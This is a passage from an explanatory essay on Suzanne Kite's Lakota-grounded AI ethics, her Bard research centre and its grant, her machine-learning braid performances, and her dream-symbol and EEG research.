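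The claim is more persuasive if it is about what an ethical review must include. Good software does not cancel out harm at a mine, and a company that publishes AI principles while ignoring its suppliers has left out part of its own conduct. That is enough to support Kite's case for looking at mines. A server made of recycled copper could still run an abusive surveillance program, and Kite accepts that clean hardware would not be enough, since she wants builders to design every component in a Good Way.

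Waiting for ethical chips also has a practical problem, because a software team would put off the part of the work it controls. The team can get proper consent for its data this year but has almost no influence over a smelter. The eight streams suggest a better approach, because different people can work on them at the same time.

According to Rural Intelligence's *Lakota-Led AI Research Explores Ethics Through Indigenous Knowledge*, Kite said in March 2026 that critics fault American Indian communities for using new technology, then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else. But her own statement from 2020, if she meant it literally, sets a standard that nobody can meet with present hardware.

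### Abundant Intelligences

The workshops led to a much larger research programme, Abundant Intelligences. Many participants helped write the proposal, according to OCAD University. The University of Hawaiʻi (2023) reported a grant of 23 million Canadian dollars, about 17 million US dollars, from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund. New Zealand is adding $1 million over four years for its own part of the programme, according to the *Catalyst* page of its business ministry, MBIE.

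Abundant Intelligences runs from March 2023 to February 2029. Its co-directors are Jason Edward Lewis and Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori-language specialist at Massey University, and it lists 48 investigators and collaborators in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. They work in "pods", local research groups tied to nearby Indigenous communities. Kite leads one through her centre at Bard.

*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) describes four pods. One, at two Canadian universities, is working on how AI systems could incorporate Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories. The Hawaiian pod is designing tools to help people care for soil, an idea it traces to Arista's pun ʻĀIna. The New Zealand pod applies Māori methods to data about language, health and kinship. Kite's pod uses Lakota art-making and research on dreams to work on protocols for wearable and digital technologies.

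Lewis and his co-authors divide the daily work into six phases: understand, imagine, formalise, develop, implement and integrate. Researchers start by listening to what a community wants from technology and finish when the new system has a place in the community's practices. Communities keep ownership and control of their data throughout. The six phases describe how to turn knowledge into software more specifically than Kite's chapter does, particularly in the formalising phase, where knowledge holders and researchers identify key concepts and relationships and encode them for a machine.

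Abundant Intelligences develops Kite's streams on data, software and governance much further than her stream on hardware, although by her account the ethics of the others depends on hardware. None of the programme's six phases is about raw materials or disposal, and its five technical areas are language, storytelling, environmental stewardship, systems of interacting agents, and the social side of learning and decision-making.

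Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing could prove too difficult, or might not change AI research in the way they hope. Even then, they would count the relationships and the newly trained Indigenous researchers as benefits. Those would be real gains, but a programme that promises to rebuild the foundations of AI should also be judged by its prototypes. It is early for that, since the timetable emphasises technical work mostly in the last two years, which begin in March 2027.

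### The centre at Bard and its federal grant

The Wíhaŋble S'a ("dreamer") Center says it aims to shape AI development through Indigenous protocols, write guidelines based on them, and bring Indigenous scholars together with AI researchers. Its partners are two Native-led arts organisations, Racing Magpie in Rapid City, South Dakota, and Forge Project in Taghkanic, New York. The pod's team includes specialists in Lakota thought, sleep, neuroscience, linguistics and design, and Bard students work on its projects.

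Bard College (2024) announced that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, had designated the centre a Humanities Research Center on AI in August 2024. The designation came with $500,000. The NEH funded four other AI centres in the same round. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a planned AI centre for fifteen colleges in the southeastern United States lost its funding a few months before it was due to open.

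Kite's centre probably lost its grant too. Candice Hopkins, the director of Forge Project, told Benallie that artist-led research centres at Bard that Forge was partnering with had "completely lost all of their federal support". She did not name them, but Kite is an artist and her centre is a Forge partner. Kite's centre had already spent some of the money, including on a machine for recording brain activity.

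In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the mass cancellation was unlawful and unconstitutional, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs. She also criticised the Department of Government Efficiency for using AI in the cancellations, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The centre still described itself as an NEH research centre in 2026, but that does not show whether it has received any of the unpaid money. It also received $93,000 in private support from the Wagner Foundation in Boston for a public art project, as Bard College (2025) announced.

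Rural Intelligence reported that 35 to 40 people came to the centre's open house on 2 March 2026 to scrape a deer hide, taste maple sap and share a lamb stew. Kite described feeding people as a way to practise reciprocity. Although nobody was building a computer, the day resembled the parts of her procedure that involve apprentices and a feast.

Two of the centre's other projects come closer. Three business students are trying to calculate the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which has proved very hard. Without these figures, nobody can say what repair a machine's makers owe. The centre also wants to store its brain and dream data on Indigenous land, under rules that elders set, following the work of Māori researchers. That would put the data and governance streams into practice, although the storage drives would still contain mined metal.

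### Whether anyone has built one

By Kite's account, nobody at her centre has yet completed the procedure. At the open house, she said of the work needed for an ethical computing system that "we're just at the beginning now". In an exercise from a City University of New York teaching text, students note down the eleven questions from a talk she gave for the University of Waterloo in November 2023, then imagine a protocol stream for AI or anything else that people make.

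Kite has also said, "There's no Indigenous AI that's been built yet." The Serpentine, a London gallery, published the remark on an undated page with the annotated script of *Everything I Say Is True*. The notes cite the Position Paper, so the page dates from 2020 or later. An all-Indigenous team had already prototyped Hua Kiʻi during the second workshop in 2019. The app was meant to recognise objects and supply the Hawaiian words for them. If an Indigenous AI is any AI that Indigenous people design for their own purposes, Kite's statement was wrong when it appeared, and Te Hiku Media's speech recognition is another counterexample.

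Kite had something more demanding in mind, "a completely different trajectory of what technology is". Hua Kiʻi does not meet that standard because its developers had to rely on existing software modules based on non-Indigenous models of language. If the standard also covers the hardware, as her chapter requires, her remarks of March 2026 suggest that the statement still holds.

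## The artworks and dream research

By 2020, when Kite described a computer that nobody has yet built, she had been performing with machine learning for at least two years, using ordinary processors and a long braid of artificial hair. She considers these performances a form of research. In *Kite Artist Statement* (2020), she wrote that "Lakota epistemology is done through artwork, especially performative or wearable artwork".

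### The hair-braid interface

Kite first built the braid with James Hurwitz and later expanded it with the artist Devin Ronneberg, according to *List Projects 31* (2025), the guide to her exhibition at the MIT List Visual Arts Center. She calls the braid "something between instrument and sculpture". The critic Rachel Tang, in ArtReview's *Kite*, identifies the software as Wekinator, a free program that Rebecca Fiebrink wrote so musicians could make instruments by giving examples instead of writing code.

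Sensors in the braid turn its movements into a stream of numbers. To train the program Wekinator, a performer holds the braid in one position, chooses a sound for it, and records the two as a pair. After a few pairs, Wekinator fits a function that maps sensor readings to sounds. When she moves the braid in a new way, the function produces a new sound.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. In this hypothetical setup, one sensor measures how far the braid is bent and another measures how far it has swung from vertical, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

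| Position of the braid | Bend | Swing | Pitch | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: hanging straight | 0 | 0 | 200 Hz | 0% |
| Example: folded double | 1 | 0 | 400 Hz | 0% |
| Example: swung out level | 0 | 1 | 200 Hz | 80% |
| New: half folded, half swung | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 Hz | 40% |

The simplest function that fits the three examples is pitch = 200 + 200 × bend and distortion = 80 × swing, which gives the last row. Wekinator can also use a neural network, which would fit a curve and give somewhat different values. Either way, the performer never writes the formula, and she can change the instrument by recording new examples.

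Wekinator is normally trained before a performance, and the function stays fixed once training ends. Although Tang writes that the braid is "actively listening and learning too", Kite therefore does most of the adapting during a performance.

In *Listener* (2018), Kite recited poetry while moving the braid, and the system recorded her voice and shuffled the recording every ten seconds. She heard only the shuffled version. In *Practising the Unattainable* (Bellow and Kite, 2021), an interview with the Métis writer Riel Bellow, she calls the effect overwhelming and says it put her into a state of listening that she cannot reach in ordinary life.

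### Four works

*Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke. (Her hair was heavy.)* (2019) is one of Kite's earliest performances with the braid. The braid's sensors control the playback of a rambling, paranoid text that she generated with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A voice repeats "Am I real? I should be real, right?" amid synthesizers, a call to prayer and foreign radio broadcasts. A second machine-learning program alters the video behind her in response to the sound. Kite was researching American conspiracy culture and the effects of nuclear weapons development on Indigenous people at the time. The piece ends with a version of the Lord's Prayer addressed to uranium: "Give us this day our daily isotopes". It shows a bad relationship with a stone, in which people worship uranium and poison themselves with it.

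*Íŋyaŋ Iyé (Telling Rock)* (2019), made with Ronneberg, lets the public handle several connected braids, and visitors' movements affect what the installation does. Its list of materials includes gold, copper and silicon alongside "song" and "machine learning decisions". In *Itówapi Čík'ala (Little Picture)*, written for a related installation, Kite and Ronneberg (2020) wrote that considering how non-humans hear and listen makes possible an engagement based on "mutual respect and responsibility". The respect has to come from the visitor, however, because yanking a braid also produces a sound.

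*Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ (Seven Little Girls)* takes its title from the Lakota name for the Pleiades. It is Kite's first score for full orchestra, but a 2023 installation of stones has the same title. The two are probably forms of one composition, since Kite often lays out a score in stones and also gives it to musicians. Tang describes another 2023 work, *Iktómiwin (My Grandfather's Vision)*, as both an installation and a score. If the two are one composition, the stones date from 2023 and the first orchestral performance from 2024.

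The American Composers Orchestra commissioned the orchestral version, and the Tucson Symphony Orchestra premiered it in September 2024. Amerind (2024), a sponsor, announced a free concert of new works by four Native American composers. Carnegie Hall's *Commissions Premieres* later listed the piece as a world premiere, but the American Composers Orchestra's March 2026 programme includes a different work by Kite. The players repeat a passage until a "dreamlike state is achieved" at seven points in the score, one for each star. They must also listen to another being, another player or the stars whenever they make a sound, and neither instruction requires a computer.

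*Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024) began with three months of Kite's dreams. She wrote them down using a "shape kit" by the Lakota designer Sadie Red Wing, a set of geometric signs such as feather, house, lightning and cloud that Lakota women traditionally used in quillwork. Kite sent the designs week by week to an embroidery machine in a New York gallery, then condensed them into one score. In the installation, the score is laid out in small stones on a mirrored floor and also appears in a video of stars.

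When Kite performs the piece, she walks through the stones and makes one movement for each sign. She worked out the movements with the Muscogee choreographer Olivia Camfield. At the centre she turns back and repeats the movements in reverse. The symmetry follows the kapémni, an hourglass-shaped Lakota symbol for the way the earth and the stars mirror each other. Sensors on her body and braid change the pitch of the sound and distort the video as she moves.

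Reports differ on who turned the dreams into signs. Tang calls the stone patterns "AI translations", and Albuquerque Journal's *Suzanne Kite’s 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection* credits the New York gallery for the embroidered version. The MIT List Visual Arts Center, which exhibited the work and drew on Kite's own writing, says she made the signs herself with Red Wing's kit. If this account, the most detailed of the three, is right, the machine learning in this work affects the performance but did not interpret the dreams.

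### How art can produce knowledge

Kite set out the theory behind these works in her 2023 doctoral dissertation at Concordia, *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There Lies the Road)*, which applies the Good Way to making art. Its central claim, as quoted by the MIT List Visual Arts Center, is that art lets people create new knowledge "while pursuing the unknowable". The artist approaches other beings through protocol, listens to them, and receives something in return, such as a song or a design. Art is then the "transformation of these relationships into physical form".

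Kite's main example is Santee Witt, a Lakota musician and a Roadman, or ceremonial leader, in the Native American Church. She asked him where new songs come from. He described singing with the birds in a tree outside his house, and said they "start chiming in" like the whistles of the Sun Dance, a major Lakota ceremony. Kite concludes that Witt is the channel, prayer is the protocol, and the song is what he receives.

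That song became part of *Wógligleya* (2021), which Kite made with the four members of Third Coast Percussion in Chicago. Each member drew a dream using Red Wing's shapes, and a designer combined the drawings into one score. The percussionists play through the score to its centre, hold a chord while Witt performs his own piece, then play back out into noise.

This work takes place within what Kite calls the cosmologyscape, a word she first heard from the Tuscarora scholar Jolene Rickard at a talk in Banff in January 2016. Kite defines it as the web of relationships among humans and non-humans in a place, including the land, the cosmos "and everything in between". In the Black Hills of South Dakota, for example, the Pleiades correspond to Black Elk Peak, and the movement of the stars guides when and where people hold ceremonies. Dreams are one way knowledge reaches a person through this web.

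Kite also draws on the Blackfoot scholar Leroy Little Bear, who says that people limit their "data intake" by accepting only what they experience while awake. He compares this to hearing one part of a radio dial. Accepting dreams as data doesn't settle what they are data about. A dream is good evidence of what someone dreamed, and it can lead to a new piece of music. The claim that it also carries information from a stone or a spirit needs separate evidence. A successful concert doesn't provide that evidence, because musicians without that belief also get ideas from dreams.

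The dissertation's claim is stronger if knowledge includes knowing how to do something. Witt knows how to receive a song, and the percussionists learned a new way of composing together. An outsider can only partly check even this, since Witt told Kite there is a lot he cannot talk about. Kite considers that secrecy part of the protocol, and a method that required him to disclose everything would break the protocol.

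### Dreams as points in space

Kite's later research at Bard applies computing to the same signs. According to Rural Intelligence, she believes the symbols in Lakota women's quillwork and beadwork form an ancient language whose shapes come from dreams and visions. In her 2026 essay, she describes treating each symbol as a possible unit of a "proto-language" and studying how symbols cluster, repeat and change across accounts of dreams. Each symbol becomes an "embedding", a list of numbers that places it near related symbols in a mathematical space.

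She does not specify how the centre calculates closeness, but a common method counts how often each sign appears in each kind of context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lightning" appears in eight dreams about storms and one about home, "cloud" in six and two, and "house" in one and nine. These counts give the points (8, 1), (6, 2) and (1, 9). Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 for two points in the same direction from the origin and 0 for two at right angles. Lightning scores about 0.98 with cloud and about 0.23 with house. Real systems use hundreds of dimensions instead of two.

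Such a map could show how a group of dreamers uses the symbols, but it would be weak evidence for an ancient language. Red Wing's kit already includes repetition, combination and reflection as conventions, so if a program finds repetition and reflection in dreamers' drawings made with the kit, those patterns may simply come from the kit. A better test would be to check whether the same patterns appear in old quillwork made before anyone had compiled the signs.

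The map is also in some tension with Kite's account of meaning. She writes that the maker of a painted hide bag does not necessarily interpret the dream in its design, but gives the bag to someone else, who uses it in ceremony and contemplates what the shapes mean. Kite wants meaning to remain "relational, never closed", whereas an embedding gives every symbol a fixed position. The two can coexist if researchers treat the map as a record of past use and not as a dictionary.

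This problem is more concrete in Oneiris, a system that matches dream accounts and sketches to Lakota symbols using CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to words, according to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, which is not a strong source. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. If the summary is accurate, how closely Oneiris matches a symbol to a dream depends heavily on how people online caption images, and much less on how Lakota women used the shapes.

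The centre's other method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical rhythms in the brain through sensors on the scalp. Rural Intelligence reported in March 2026 that researchers were taking EEG recordings of people doing beadwork, to test whether beading brings on a dreamlike state. The researchers use machine learning to analyse the recordings faster. Kite writes that this does not extract thoughts and is closer to "witnessing the physiological traces of subtle focus".

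Neither her essay nor the news report includes any results, and the centre does not appear to have published any. The hypothesis is also too broad. Kite told Rural Intelligence that dreaming "could be a flow state", but many absorbing tasks produce one, so beading would count as dreaming almost by definition. A useful study would compare beading with both sleep and another repetitive handcraft, such as knitting. Even a clear result would be evidence only about the beader's brain, not about whether the design came "from another realm", as Kite puts it.

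### Who controls the dreams

Kite writes that communities should govern every dataset, EEG recording and symbolic image that comes from them. Her braid easily meets something like this standard. The training examples are her own movements, which Tang describes as a "Lakȟóta dataset", and the music it alters often comes from improvisers Kite recorded for the purpose. Tang says the projects also let Kite pass research money to Lakota elders. Everyone who contributes can know what the system is for and can ask Kite to stop.

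This works because the model is tiny. Mapping a few sensors to a few sounds takes perhaps dozens of examples, which one person can make in an afternoon. A large language model needs the writing of millions of people, most of whom its makers will never meet. Kite's practice shows that an artist can do interesting work with machine learning with consent, and it suggests that some other small tasks could be done this way, but it doesn't provide a method for getting consent from millions of people.

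Not all of her work meets the standard, either. The voice in *Her hair was heavy* depends on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on about eight million web pages without asking their authors. Te Tuhi's *Fever Dream* describes a 2021 installation by Kite and Ronneberg that combines GPT-2 text with video "scraped from the internet". The critic Christopher Green called the installation a "conspiracy generator for settler futurity". Both pieces attack the culture they borrow from, so the borrowing makes artistic sense, but the people in the footage were not consulted.

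Kite runs the project *Cosmologyscape* with the artist Alisha B. Wormsley. For its performance at Carnegie Hall on 11 March 2026, audience members could submit their dreams through a website. An AI app was to translate the dreams into symbols on a screen, and four soloists, including Kite on violin, would improvise on what they saw, according to Sequenza21's *American Composers Orchestra Performs a New Work Crowd-Sourced by Dreams*. In *Cosmologyscape*, Kite and Wormsley (2026) describe 26 symbols, some Lakota and some African American. The Lakota symbols move dreams into this world, and the African American symbols communicate information for liberation and remember ancestry. Other versions of the project include beaded silk quilts and benches shaped by dreams, so that "you can rest on the data", as Kite told Rural Intelligence.

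Participants in *Cosmologyscape* volunteer their dreams, which is better than scraping them. But Kite's rule gives control of data to the community where it originates, and a concert audience in New York is not a community with elders who could govern its dreams. The symbols also belong to traditions that most of the dreamers do not share, so it is not obvious whether the dreamers or those traditions' communities should decide what happens to the result.

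### Mimicking human language

Kite's sharpest criticism of commercial AI is in the same 2026 essay. She writes that the best-funded systems became viable because they can mimic human language, and asks why anyone assumes that language and the written word are so good for the world. "Perhaps it is language itself that has gotten us into this mess," she says. She adds that nothing about mimicry implies goodness or truth for a whole community.

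Kite is right that fluent text need not be true, as the voice in *Her hair was heavy* shows. Her description is less accurate for the systems of 2026, which companies also buy because they write working software. Her alternative is still hard to assess. She wants researchers to develop new kinds of AI, not only criticise existing ones, and she proposes starting from shapes and dreams. Creative Capital, an arts funder, describes her plan for a system to "converse through dreams with the computer" using beadwork designs while she sleeps on a hill in South Dakota. A system trained on shapes could mimic them as a chatbot mimics sentences, so changing the medium does not by itself solve the problem she identifies.

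### What critics have said

Critics have mostly been sympathetic, and several wrote for institutions that were showing the work. In an essay for the 2021 exhibition *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)*, Bellow calls the exhibition "an open ceremony". The MIT List Visual Arts Center connects Kite's performances to the Stó:lō scholar Dylan Robinson's idea of "hungry listening", a settler habit of consuming Indigenous music for information and familiar pleasures. By this account, pieces that are hard to notate or follow resist that habit.

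Tang also raises the question of who can read the scores, describing the stones in *Dreamlike Star* as instructions for musicians, "should they be able to read" them. Kite wants her work to be legible first to her elders. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes outside criticism difficult, because a visitor who finds a piece obscure cannot tell whether it has failed or is meant for someone else. The Albuquerque Journal's reviewer wrote that visitors to Kite's exhibition *Dreaming with AI* probably need to be at least a little curious about dreams to enjoy it.

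### Instrument or kin

Tang also reports that Kite sees AI as "a vessel, instrument or other kind of conduit" rather than a collaborator. This sounds like a retreat from her position in 2018, when she and her co-authors asked people to make AI systems their kin instead of treating them as tools.

A conduit can have high standing in Kite's work, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Witt is a channel for songs, and Kite describes the human body as a channel between the land and the cosmos. *Postmodernism Is Not Permission* (Kite, 2023) gives the example of George Sword, the Oglala holy man, whose ceremonial outfit was made from animals. Sword communicated with the outfit and, through it, with spirits. In her notes for Vera List Center's *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)*, Kite writes that "we must feast our technological tools" and try to give more than we receive, so she evidently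 thinks that tools can be owed something.

It is harder to explain why AI is not a collaborator. Kite has described every act of creation as a collaboration between stars and stones, and if computers are melted stones, they should be collaborators too. She could answer that the stones in the machine collaborate while the trained model only carries signals. That answer would fit her 2018 argument, which supports obligations to a computer's materials better than obligations to its software. But it would leave little room for the self-aware AI that Pechawis imagined welcoming into Cree life.

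The institutions that present her work are less careful with the distinction. SFMOMA's *Kite* (2026) advertised "kindred collaborations between humans and machines" for a performance with student musicians, whereas the University of Manitoba's *Dreaming into Systems* calls AI a medium that carries symbolic knowledge. Creative Capital describes conversing with the computer, which implies that the computer is a second party, unless it only transmits what someone else says.

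Calling AI an instrument also has the practical advantage of keeping responsibility with people. Kite takes responsibility for her own art seriously. She once exhibited a badly stuffed young deer, bought on eBay for $1,000, to show the horror of how settlers treat animals. A non-Indigenous artist then used her piece to justify an installation in Tulsa with dead owls, which many Indigenous cultures consider taboo. Kite called this a gross misinterpretation but took personal responsibility for it, and wrote in 2023 that she should start getting her own hides from Indigenous hunters. The deer hide at her centre's open house in March 2026 came from a neighbour who hunts with a bow. She hoped to get the next year's hide from hunters of the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, whose Mohican ancestors lived in the area.
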